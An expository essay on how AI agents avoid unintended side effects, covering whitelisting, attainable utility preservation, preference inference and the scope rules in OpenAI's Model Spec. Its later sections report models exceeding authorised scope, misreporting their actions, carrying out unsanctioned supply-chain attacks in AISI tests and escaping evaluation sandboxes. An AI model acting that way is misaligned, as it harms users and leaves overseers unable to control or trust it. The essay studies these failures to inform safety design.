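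Twelve people each corrected a robot arm while it carried a cup, changing its distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. Bobu and colleagues then recalculated $\hat\beta$ as if the robot's model included only some of these features. The estimate was significantly higher for corrections of included features, and close to 0 for the others. Corrections of the missing features still changed the included ones noticeably, so a robot that treated every correction as relevant would have learned the wrong thing from them.

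When $\hat\beta$ is low, the robot mostly leaves its objective unchanged. This avoids the mistake, but the robot still doesn't learn what the person wanted. If the objective is revised in rounds, the low value could prompt the human to look for a missing attribute. But a clumsy push can also produce a low value, even when no attribute is missing.

### Lists that are too long

Since leaving out an attribute can do so much harm, the designer could list everything that might matter, but this can limit gains in the other attributes. Suppose the designer is unsure whether well-being matters. If they list it and always hold it at its current level, the other three attributes can reach a total of 12.37, compared with 17.32 if they leave it out and the agent drains it.

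Listing an attribute that turns out to be worthless therefore loses 4.95. Leaving out one that turns out to be worth $w$ per unit loses $7w - 4.95$, which grows without limit as $w$ does. If well-being is worth 3 per unit when it matters, listing it is better on average if the chance that it matters is above about 24%. If it is worth 10 per unit, the chance only has to be above about 7%.

People can also correct a needless item more easily than a missing one. An agent that plans ahead can work out which restrictions limit it most and ask about those, as Zhang and colleagues' robot does, so people tend to find out about needless items. The agent has no such cue to ask about a missing item, and the damage may be permanent by the time people notice.

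This is a reason to make the list long, but each needless item ties up resources, and on a long enough list some item will block every useful action, as the wall-to-wall rug blocked the robot with the box. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes a similar point about other constraints on agents, such as keeping a policy close to an earlier one or stopping its learning early. These reduce the risk from a misspecified reward but also limit the value the system can produce. The paper calls getting the safety without that loss an important open problem.

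### Listing what may change

Since omissions from a list of things to hold are so costly, a designer can instead list what the agent may change. TurnTrout, in *Worrying about the Vase*, a forum post from 2018, calls this whitelisting. (TurnTrout is the forum name of Alex Turner.)

The agent divides what it observes into objects and assigns probabilities to what each one might be. It receives a penalty in proportion to how much its actions shift these probabilities, unless the change is on the whitelist. Suppose it is 95% sure that an object is a vase, bumps into it, and is then 95% sure that the object is a heap of shards. It has moved 90 percentage points of probability from "vase" to "shards", and the penalty covers the whole shift unless the whitelist allows that change. The agent can collect the allowed changes from recordings of acceptable behaviour, so the designer does not have to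 write the list by hand. Each entry applies in only one direction, so the list can allow the agent to turn shards into a vase without allowing the reverse.

TurnTrout tested whitelisting in 100 randomly generated grid worlds, where an agent earned reward for reaching a goal quickly but not for leaving the objects on the way intact. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. The agent with the whitelist completed every level without a side effect when its sensors had moderate noise.

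According to the post, "an incomplete whitelist means missed opportunities, but not unsafe behavior". The attribute model supports this if the agent obeys the whitelist strictly, because every attribute not on the list then stays at its current level, whether or not anyone has thought of it. Proposition 2 therefore holds as before. Suppose the designer whitelists changes to two attributes at a time and works through ad revenue, engagement quality and diversity, but forgets well-being. Well-being stays at 7, and utility never falls between rounds and approaches 19.37. When the designer instead listed the attributes to hold, the same oversight led to a utility of 17.32, after a first round that made the human worse off. A weaker form of Proposition 5 also holds. If the agent makes enough progress in each round, the rounds lead to the best state available with the forgotten attributes at their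 current levels.

TurnTrout's version can depart from the list, because it adds a penalty to the reward and a large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty. Zhang and colleagues' robot comes closer to following the list strictly, because it treats every unknown feature as locked.

Both versions also assume that the agent's description of the world includes whatever matters, because an agent can penalise a change only if it can represent it. In TurnTrout's example, a strong magnet passed over a hard drive destroys the data but leaves the object looking like a hard drive. Similarly, a recommender that describes its world as videos, rankings and clicks has no entry for community well-being, so no change to well-being can violate its whitelist. The list of what people value no longer has to be complete, but the agent's vocabulary does. This is an improvement, since a vocabulary can cover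 a thing without anyone having decided that it matters.

The agent's concepts can change, too. Suppose the list forbids breaking up a tiled floor. If the agent later comes to see the floor as a collection of separate tiles, removing one no longer counts as breaking anything. TurnTrout also notes that an agent that has to filter out sensor noise may treat a slow enough side effect as noise, much as a designer might overlook an attribute that falls by 1% each round.

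The whitelisting agent also prevents other people from making changes. Comparisons with inaction are meant to reduce this kind of interference. In the extreme case, the agent could lock objects away to stop anyone from altering them. One commenter under the post concluded that whitelisting would help with household robots but would probably stop helping somewhere between those and a superintelligence.

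### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Attainable utility preservation needs neither kind of list. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) treats reward specification as a repeated game in which the designers correct the agent's reward function after each round. The agent should do well by the correct reward function over the whole game, rather than by the version it has in the current round. Hadfield-Menell also co-developed the model of rounds, and the setting is almost the same. But Turner and colleagues want the agent to preserve something different, its ability to serve the correct objective later, once the designers have worked out what that is.

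Nobody knows the correct objective yet, so the agent uses stand-ins. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, which can be random. For each one, $Q_i(s, a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent could collect under $R_i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then did its best. Let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing. The agent then optimises

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

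The numerator measures how much the action changes the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals, and the denominator makes the result independent of the scale of the rewards. Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, with attainable values of 10, 8 and 6 if the agent does nothing. If knocking over a vase would lower only the second value, to 5, the penalty is $\lambda \cdot 3/24 = 0.125\lambda$.

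Gains in ability count as much as losses. An agent that escapes shutdown becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, but its designers need to be able to shut it down and correct it.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small gridworlds with 30 random auxiliary rewards. Three were versions of the tests with the box, the off switch and the rescued vase. In the other two, the agent could bump into a person or stop a pallet on its way to someone. An agent that used the method and planned with a perfect model of its world avoided all five faults. An ordinary learning agent avoided only the faults with the person and the pallet, and relative reachability, the measure based on which states the agent can still get to, avoided three. A version of the method without a model disabled the off switch, because it looked only one step ahead and detected only a small part of the effect.

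In the world with the box, five random auxiliary rewards were enough to protect it. If the agent's ability to pursue one goal were unrelated to its ability to pursue another, it would have needed an enormous number of random goals before one happened to protect the box. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that these abilities tend to rise and fall together.

### Results in larger worlds

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder benchmark and noted that attainable utility preservation, like relative reachability, needed more research before it could work in large, changing environments. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which grid cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns reward for creating grey cells in certain places or removing red ones. The grid also contains fragile patterns of green cells that do not affect the reward,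 so they resemble unlisted attributes.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) addresses this problem with a single auxiliary reward. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning to pursue that reward, then trained on the real task with the penalty. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end with what they would have become if the agent had never acted. The results are relative to an agent trained without a penalty.

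| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green patterns | 28% | higher |
| Create grey cells, more green patterns | 63% | lower |
| Create grey cells among randomly appearing yellow ones | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

Turner and colleagues also trained an agent with a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value, which is close to holding the whole grid fixed. In two of the static tasks, this agent did less damage than one trained with their method but earned less reward. Where yellow cells appeared at random, it usually earned no reward.

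These results are good for a method that contains no information about green cells, but they call for some caution. The researchers tested the agents on the same grids they had trained on, except in one set of further runs, and results varied between batches of grids. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards worked less well than using one, which surprised the researchers because more had been better in the small gridworlds. The size of $\lambda$ also matters a great deal, and the agent stops moving if it is large enough.

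*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) says the method's main limitations include having no principled way to choose $\lambda$, needing to compute all the auxiliary values, and having no formal guarantee on how often the agent will violate a safety requirement.

### What attainable utility preservation guarantees

The theorems in the 2019 work show only that the learning process settles down. The closest thing to a guarantee about behaviour is a proposition in the SafeLife paper. Suppose the agent can get from state $s$ to state $s'$ in $k$ steps and back again in $k$ steps. For any reward between 0 and 1 per step, the best attainable totals from the two states then differ by at most

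$$\frac{1-\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The reasoning is that an agent in the worse state can always spend $k$ steps walking to the better one and carry on from there. At worst, it earns nothing on the way. With $\gamma = 0.996$, a change that the agent can undo in ten steps lowers its prospects by at most 3.9% of the maximum, whatever the goal. This covers goals nobody has thought of, which a list of attributes cannot do. But it says nothing about irreversible changes, and those are the ones that matter most.

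Preserving the ability to reach a level is also different from preserving the level itself. In the recommender model, the agent can move resource back as easily as it took it. An agent that drained diversity and well-being to 0 could still reach $(5, 5, 5, 5)$ later, so the penalty would only reflect the time needed to get back. Utility could fall to 14.14 in a round, but the designer could then correct the proxy, and the best state would still be available. Holding protects the utility the human has now, while attainable utility preservation tries to protect the utility they could still have after the next correction. Attainable utility preservation therefore gives weaker protection within a round but allows more useful work.

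The model also leaves out the fact that people who have left a community do not come back when the ranking changes. The penalty would count that loss only if it affected the auxiliary goals. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that this method protects the agent's own future options. A harm that leaves those options intact goes unpenalised. Turner and colleagues raise the related problem in the SafeLife paper that an agent's distant effects may not show up in its auxiliary values.

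### Inferring what to hold from the state of the world

A third approach infers the list from the current state of the world. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) starts from the observation that people have usually been living and working in a place before a robot arrives. If people have been walking through a room for months and a vase in the middle is still intact, that is evidence that they care about the vase.

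Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times, and a person who didn't care about the vase would walk through it half the time. If she didn't care, the vase would have had only about a 0.1% chance of surviving, but if she did, it would almost certainly have survived. A robot that started with even odds should now put the odds that she cares at about a thousand to one. The robot learns much less from the carpet, which looks the same whether or not she likes to walk on it.

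Shah and colleagues turn this into an algorithm. They assume that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of features, $\theta^\top f(s)$, and that she acted for some number of steps before the robot arrived, mostly choosing good actions. The probability of the state $s_0$ that the robot finds is then a sum over all the pasts that could have led to it,

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} p(\text{past} \mid \theta).$$

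The algorithm looks for the weights $\theta$ that make $s_0$ most likely and adds them to the reward the designer specified. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) interprets the present state more simply, as a choice people unintentionally made from all the states the world could have been in.

Shah and colleagues compared their robot with three others. One optimised only the specified reward, one added a penalty for any change from the initial features, and one used relative reachability.

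| Test | Specified reward only | Penalty for departures | Relative reachability | Inference from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the way to a door | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Avoid a moving toy train | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Pick apples, with no reward specified | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries, though the reward doesn't mention it | fails | fails | fails | passes |
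| Avoid a vase that Alice never went near | fails | passes | passes | fails |

The robot penalized for departures from the starting state broke the train at once, because a broken train stays in the same place. The robot that inferred preferences from the state gave weight to whether the train worked but not to where it was. It also inferred that Alice wanted the train to keep running, because a battery was missing and the train was moving, so it delivered another battery. An agent that only held unmentioned attributes at their current levels would not have done this. However, Shah and colleagues question whether a robot should pursue tasks it has inferred, because it might do those instead of the one it was given.

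The last test shows how the inferred list can be incomplete. The vase stood away from any route Alice would have taken, so the robot could infer nothing from its survival and walked through it. When the robot did not know where Alice had started, it considered pasts in which she would have passed the vase, and it avoided breaking the vase. The problem is more serious for things that people depend on but have never had to protect. Shah and colleagues mention the oxygen in the atmosphere, which is there in spite of what people do, so the robot would not infer that anyone wants it.

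The method also makes the strong assumptions that the robot has a correct model of how the world works, that the world is small enough to enumerate, and that a person has written the features by hand. An attribute without a feature can never get a weight, so the list of features must itself be complete. No result like Proposition 2 holds for this method, because the weights are estimates, and a valuable attribute whose weight is estimated as 0 gets no protection.

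The inference can also go wrong with the recommender. An agent that finds it at $(1, 1, 7, 7)$ and assumes that people arranged it to suit themselves will look for weights that make this state the best one. Under this resource constraint, the best levels are proportional to the weights, so the agent concludes that diversity and well-being are each worth seven times as much as ad revenue. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine this as the starting state of a system with a chronological or random ranking, and nobody chose that state for its balance.

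The outcome depends on the weight $\lambda$ given to the designer's proxy $s_A + s_B$ relative to the inferred weights. The four attributes then have weights of $1+\lambda$, $1+\lambda$, 7 and 7. At $\lambda = 0$, the agent leaves everything as it is, for a utility of 16. At $\lambda = 6$, the weights are equal and the agent goes straight to the best state, which has a utility of 20. At $\lambda = 48$, it ends at $(7, 7, 1, 1)$, where utility is again 16, and at higher values the human ends up worse off than at the start. The range of safe values is wide, even though the inferred weights are badly wrong. But Shah and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ for each method in their experiments, and a designer who doesn't know the true utility would have to guess it.

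They suggest separating what Alice was trying to do from what she was trying not to disturb, and having the robot keep only the second part. They also suggest that the robot could ask Alice about conflicts between the inferred reward and the specified one. In a scheme with rounds, the inferred weights could then serve as a draft list of attributes to hold, which the human corrects. The agent should infer this draft from the state before its own first round. If it had already drained well-being to 0 before inferring the weights, it would take the 0 as a sign that nobody cared about well-being.

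## Language-model agents and changes nobody asked for

A language-model agent is a program in which a model such as GPT or Claude follows instructions in ordinary language, using tools to do things like edit files or make payments. People who use one seldom list what should stay the same. They ask it to fix a memory leak or book a trip, and expect it to leave everything else alone. Each message serves as a proxy for what the user wants, and the next message revises it. The unmentioned attributes are the user's other files, data, accounts and money.

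### How the formal scheme carries over

| Part of the scheme | Counterpart in a language-model agent | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | the user's message | it has no formula, so the agent has to interpret it |
| Revision | the user's next message | it usually adds to earlier messages instead of replacing them |
| Held attributes | whatever the message leaves out | nobody has a list |
| Reference level | the state of those things when the agent starts | a file has an exact copy, but a colleague's goodwill does not |
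| Sensitivity | how much the user would mind a change | the agent guesses it from context |

Proposition 2 requires only that the held attributes end up as they began, not that anyone assign them numbers. If an agent fixes the memory leak and everything else the user cares about stays the same, the user gains exactly what the fix is worth to them. Checking that files stayed the same is easier than checking anything in the recommender, because a computer can compare every file with a copy from before the task.

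But holding the contents of files fixed does not guarantee the working program that the user wants. Suppose the agent fixes the leak by altering what the image function returns. Five other files call that function, and they no longer work even though they are identical to their copies.

Literally holding everything unmentioned fixed would also stop the agent from acting at all. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document on how the company's models should behave. Its examples of side effects include sending emails and deleting files, but also merely generating text, since that takes the user's time and money. Booking a trip takes money too, even if the user's message doesn't mention any. An instruction therefore carries some unstated permissions, and the agent has to judge how far they reach. OpenAI limits the model to goals that are "directly stated or logically dictated by the instructions".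 If a user is having trouble with a peer, the model may suggest ways to approach the peer, but it must never message the peer on its own.

Some failures do not involve unmentioned attributes. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an agent to clean up their desktop and the agent deletes all the files. The request was about those files, so holding everything else fixed would not have saved them. The user did not specify what "clean" meant, which is closer to a proxy with the wrong weights than to one with a missing attribute.

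In 2025 OpenAI's Model Spec classed this case as a misaligned goal, separate from execution errors, in which the model understands the task but makes a mistake, such as giving a wrong dosage. The newest edition puts both under failures that originate with the model. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a newsletter post comparing the editions, thezvi prefers to keep the distinction. The formal scheme supports that view because the two faults need different remedies. A question or a corrected instruction can clear up a misunderstanding, but an execution error is a drift, so the user needs a tight tolerance and a way to undo it.

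Revision also works differently. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, each new proxy replaces the last. In a conversation, a later message overrides an earlier one of the same authority only where they conflict, and OpenAI tells the model to assume, when in doubt, that the earlier context still matters. Users can also leave standing instructions. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has told ChatGPT to keep them from ordering sweets on impulse and later asks for a chocolate fondant. The model should ask once and order it if the user confirms the exception. If the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, it should not ask.

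thezvi thinks users should be able to tie their own hands more firmly than that. The formal model has no place for such a wish, since its human can revise anything at any time and never regrets a revision.

### The written rules

OpenAI published the current edition of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the rules on whose instructions apply also cover incomplete instructions, where the company expects an agent to fill in details by itself while controlling its real-world effects. The rules for incomplete instructions have two parts, one on scope and one on side effects.

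The scope is an agreement between user and agent that, in the 2025 edition, settles which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the agent must stop and ask. In OpenAI's example of a business trip to London, the assistant proposes flights from San Francisco, three nights near Canary Wharf and airport transfers before booking anything, with a total budget of at most \$4,000 and everything finished within 24 hours. The user can correct any item. After that, the agent must keep to the scope even when going beyond it seems to be in the user's best interest. If it can't finish the task within the scope, or could do much better with a wider one, it must ask. Clubic reports that the 2026 edition has the same budget, deadline and rule against going beyond the scope.

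This is a whitelist in the sense of the previous section, and it is useful because it is strict. An agent that could leave the scope whenever it judged the result good for the user would be trading off attributes by guessing how much of one the user would give up for another.

Three other rules in the 2025 edition correspond to conditions in the formal model. Every scope has a timer, and when it runs out the agent stops until the user confirms a new scope, so a round cannot run indefinitely while the user is away. Sub-agents must work under the same scope and obey the same requests to stop. The model must not pursue self-preservation or try to evade shutdown, which matches Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's key condition that the agent leaves the human free to revise it or switch it off. thezvi reports that the 2026 edition adds a section on actively supporting correction and shutdown, and a rule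 against getting round a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. The formal model has only one agent, so a rule about delegation is unnecessary there.

Even within the scope, the model should keep side effects small, especially irreversible ones. OpenAI prefers changes that the agent can reverse itself to changes that the user would have to reverse. Before an irreversible step, the agent should consider backing up the current state, doing a dry run or writing down how to undo the step. A backup stores the reference level, so the user can reject a change in the next round that would otherwise be permanent.

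When the agent cannot tell what the user would prefer and cannot easily ask, it should make assumptions that would be acceptable across the plausible scenarios. This is nearly Bewley's rule of moving only to an option that is better under every admissible weighting. Suppose a user wants old promotional emails gone. Deleting them is worth 10 to the user if they are all junk, but loses 50 if some contain vouchers the user meant to keep. Archiving them is worth 9 in either case, and leaving them alone is worth 0. Archiving is therefore better than leaving them alone in both cases, while deleting is better only if they are all junk. In OpenAI's version of this example, the compliant assistant proposes to archive the emails and to show the user a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any.

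Taken together, the rules divide an agent's options roughly as follows.

| What the agent should do | When |
|---|---|
| Act | the change is inside the scope, proportionate to the task and easy to undo |
| Ask first | the step is costly and the user may have made a mistake, the instruction fits badly with what they seem to want, or its source is unclear |
| Ask for a wider scope | the task can't be finished within the current one, or the result would be much better |
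| Leave alone | the change is outside the scope, or it is a high-risk activity, such as hacking or acquiring resources, that no instruction explicitly allows |

Two of Clubic's examples from the 2026 edition show that a broad instruction does not lift every hold. In one, a user tells ChatGPT to get a \$150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for the bereaved. The model may not invent a death in the family. It must admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. In the other, the model may pay a supplier's recurring bills below \$5,000 without asking, but it must stop if there is a problem with the bank details. The user named an amount and a supplier and assumed that the rest of the payment was in order. When that assumption fails, the permission no longer means what it did, just as a proxy can become wrong when a held level changes.

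The 2026 edition also changes who can override the rule on side effects. In 2025 it was a root-level rule, which no user, developer or system message could override. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that controlling side effects is now a user-level principle, with clearer guidance on authorisation and on trade-offs between goals. thezvi regrets the change but cites the view of Opus, one of Anthropic's models, that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already permit.

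The change makes sense for a scheme that depends on revision, because the user has to be able to release a hold. But under the 2025 definitions, developers who build products on the model can also override user-level defaults. Unless the new edition limits this, a developer could release a hold on things that belong to the user or to someone outside the conversation. The problem doesn't arise in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where a single human owns every attribute.

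According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models also need to understand human intentions and values so that they can judge well in cases their instructions don't cover. This is in tension with holding, which leaves anything unmentioned unchanged. OpenAI limits the judgement by telling the model not to treat its prediction of a user's decision as the user's actual decision. A model that helps someone compare job offers may use a priority they mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows the assumption and lets them correct it. The inferred preference is then a draft for the user to edit, like the list that Shah and colleagues' method could supply.

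*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and it plays a crucial role in training. It relies more on reasons and judgement than on separate rules for scope. On long autonomous tasks, Claude should look for ways to avoid losing time to waiting, for example by asking a human a question and continuing with other work, or by keeping its choices clear and reversible. It should take special care before destructive actions, when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

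The constitution also covers work that Claude leaves undone. thezvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage saying that Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, though it need not give its reasons. If an agent silently holds something back, the user will write the next message with a false picture of the current state. thezvi sums up another default as acting broadly unless told not to, but this concerns which requests Claude takes on, not what it may change along the way.

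Both companies describe these texts as aims. Anthropic warns in *Claude’s new constitution* that Claude's outputs may not always live up to the document, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI has made a similar admission about its current models.

### How well the newest models stay within scope

In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports two main reasons. The model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to do without checking back, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

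An agent that acts outside its scope fails to hold unmentioned attributes at their current levels. An agent that misreports its actions undermines the next revision, because the user relies on the report to decide what to write. Staying in scope and reporting accurately can each partly make up for a lack of the other. If an agent oversteps but reports it honestly, the user can reverse the change in the next round. If its reports are poor but it never leaves its scope, the user has less to discover. A model that does worse on both loses this protection.

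The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but that the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, did not name them. Without the scores or the size of the tests, outsiders can't tell whether the regression was slight or serious. OpenAI gave up a planned launch, which suggests that its staff did not think it was slight.

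The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release. AISI put it in simulated cybersecurity exercises and counted the runs in which the model completed an unsanctioned attack on the software supply chain (tampering with software that others depend on). Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports the results.

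| Model | Runs with a completed, unsanctioned attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0%, in a smaller set of tests |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

The rate is more than four times as high for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of these runs directly tested a whitelist written in words. AISI explicitly told the model that anything not listed as in scope was outside the authorised environment, but in some tests the model still attacked simulated targets that were not on the list.

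In these runs, the whitelist was complete and correct, and the model understood it. Even so, the model sometimes took actions it had concluded were out of scope, because they seemed harmless or because nobody had explicitly forbidden them. An agent that exempts whatever it thinks harmless is weighing the held attributes for itself, so the guarantee of Proposition 2 no longer holds. An agent that goes ahead because nobody forbade the action is treating a list of what may change as a list of what may not, which leaves every unlisted attribute open to change.

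There are good reasons not to apply these percentages to everyday work. The exercises involved attacking computer systems, so a model that went beyond the task would naturally do so by attacking. OpenAI's usual safeguards were switched off. AISI also noted that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation, although under OpenAI's rules, its models should treat side effects as real even in tests. For ordinary tasks, the clearest evidence is the finding in *Implicit Intelligence* that agents often leave temporary changes in place.

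Greater capability alone will not solve the problem, and the newest models may have more trouble with it. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at avoiding what OpenAI calls model laziness, or stopping before a task is complete. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it remains difficult to keep an agent within its scope and still have it push through obstacles. To an agent working on a task, a missing permission looks much like any other obstacle, so training that rewards the agent for getting past a failed test or a missing file may also teach it to get past a limit on what it is allowed to do.

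An evaluation of scope needs to measure both how often an agent exceeds its scope and how many tasks it finishes. An agent that declined every task would never exceed its scope, and counting only finished tasks would favour an agent that ignores limits.

### The cost of asking

An agent can get work done without exceeding its scope by asking the user, but people have limited attention. OpenAI warns that if a scope is so narrow that users have to confirm trivial actions, they could learn to approve every request automatically.

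Suppose a task takes 40 actions, 2 of which would do damage, and the user reads 6 approval requests carefully and approves the rest without checking them. The user doesn't know in advance which requests deserve attention, so the 6 are a random selection from those they receive. Suppose also that the agent can rank its actions by risk well enough that both harmful ones fall in the top 10.

| Which actions the agent asks about | Harmful actions the user stops, on average |
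|---|---|
| The 6 riskiest | 1.2 of 2 |
| The 10 riskiest | 1.2 of 2 |
| All 40 | 0.3 of 2 |

Asking about everything protects the user only a quarter as well as asking about 6 things, and it interrupts them nearly seven times as often. If the agent could not rank its actions at all, each row would come to 0.3, so the extra questions would still add no protection. How well the agent picks its questions matters more than how many it asks. Minimax-regret queries address the problem of picking questions for a robot with a model of its world. Language-model agents have no such model to compute regret from, so they have to judge the stakes from context.

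The user can save attention by settling several points at once. In the London example, one message covers the flights, the hotel, the transfers, the budget and the deadline. If the agent asked before each booking, the user would face at least four requests over a day. The single message is longer, though, and a user who skims it still approves everything in it. OpenAI asks for scopes that resolve the most consequential uncertainties and avoid unnecessary exchanges, which in practice means including the budget and leaving out the choice between an aisle and a window seat.

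An agent should sometimes ask about a matter the user did not raise. thezvi discusses an example from the 2026 edition in which a user asks for chicken pad thai from anywhere nearby, under \$20, and an earlier order shows that the user has a severe peanut allergy. The good response is to find a restaurant and ask whether to add a note about the allergy. It would be wrong to place the order without mentioning the allergy to the user, and also wrong to add the note without asking, because that shares private medical information with a restaurant without the user's permission. thezvi finds the case odd, because pad thai normally comes with peanuts and few people with a severe allergy would order it. Asking is still the better choice, because a short question takes seconds and either guess could do harm that the user would not have chosen.

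### Instructions and enforced permissions

A user can hold an attribute at its current level by telling the agent to leave it alone or by making sure the agent cannot change it. The second option is often easy on a computer. For example, an agent without write access to a folder cannot change the files in it, however it interprets its instructions.

OpenAI's release notes, *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), describe an enforced hold on spending. ChatGPT Wallet, introduced on 13 November 2026, lets an agent shop for the user. Before the agent pays, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. Wallet supplies substitute card details for each checkout, so the agent never sees the real ones. The user's money therefore stays at its current level until the user approves a payment, regardless of how the agent behaves. This adds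 to the number of approvals, and a user can scan their face without reading the total.

The AISI tests show why instructions alone are weak protection for anything valuable. Even a much better agent, one that stays within its scope in 99% of tasks, would leave it about once a week if it did 20 tasks every working day. When each slip is small and the user accepts the result as the new normal, the slips accumulate like any other drift.

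Enforced limits have failed as well. Digital Trends reports that an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions, after which OpenAI stopped the affected training run and paused tool use for its most capable systems. In a larger incident last summer, agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation while trying to complete their assignment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Eastern Eye reports that more than 1,000 agents were involved. These reports can't be compared directly with AISI's rates because they don't count the runs in which the limits held.

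| | Holding by instruction | Holding by permission |
|---|---|---|
| What it can cover | anything the user can put into words | whatever the system can block: folders, accounts, payments, network addresses |
| How it fails | the agent misreads the instruction or decides to make an exception | the restriction has a gap, or the user grants too much |
| What the user has to do | mention it, or trust the agent to infer it | set it up, and approve exceptions |
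| Effect on useful work | the agent can adapt to the case | the agent stops even where the user would have said yes |

Multiplying the failure rates of instructions and restrictions would underestimate how often both fail, because the failures are not independent. If an agent ignored 5% of its instructions and 1% of the restrictions had a gap, multiplying would give a joint failure only once in 2,000 times. But an agent that has decided to carry on past an instruction will also try other ways in when a restriction stops it, so the gaps will turn up mostly in the cases where the instruction has already failed. A restriction should therefore be built to withstand an agent that is looking for a way around it, and a failure rate measured on well-behaved agents is of little use to its designers.

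Permissions are also coarse. An agent allowed to edit a project can change any file in it, including files the task doesn't involve, and an agent allowed to send email can send the wrong message. Access to a folder is all or nothing, like the permissions that Zhang and colleagues' robot asks for, but users usually mean to allow something narrower.

OpenAI's 2025 rules suggest a way to narrow the gap. They call for the agent to record each scope in a partly structured form, with fields for the tools it may use, the latest time, the maximum cost and any limits on particular tools, plus a space for free text. Software can enforce the fields without interpreting anything, so a \$4,000 limit can block a payment of \$4,001 regardless of the agent's judgement. The free text still depends on the agent's reading, and it holds the user's less tangible concerns, such as keeping a pregnancy out of a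 message to colleagues, another of Clubic's examples. No access rule can distinguish a sentence that reveals the pregnancy from one that proposes a different restaurant, so the user has to rely on the agent's judgement or read the message before it goes out.
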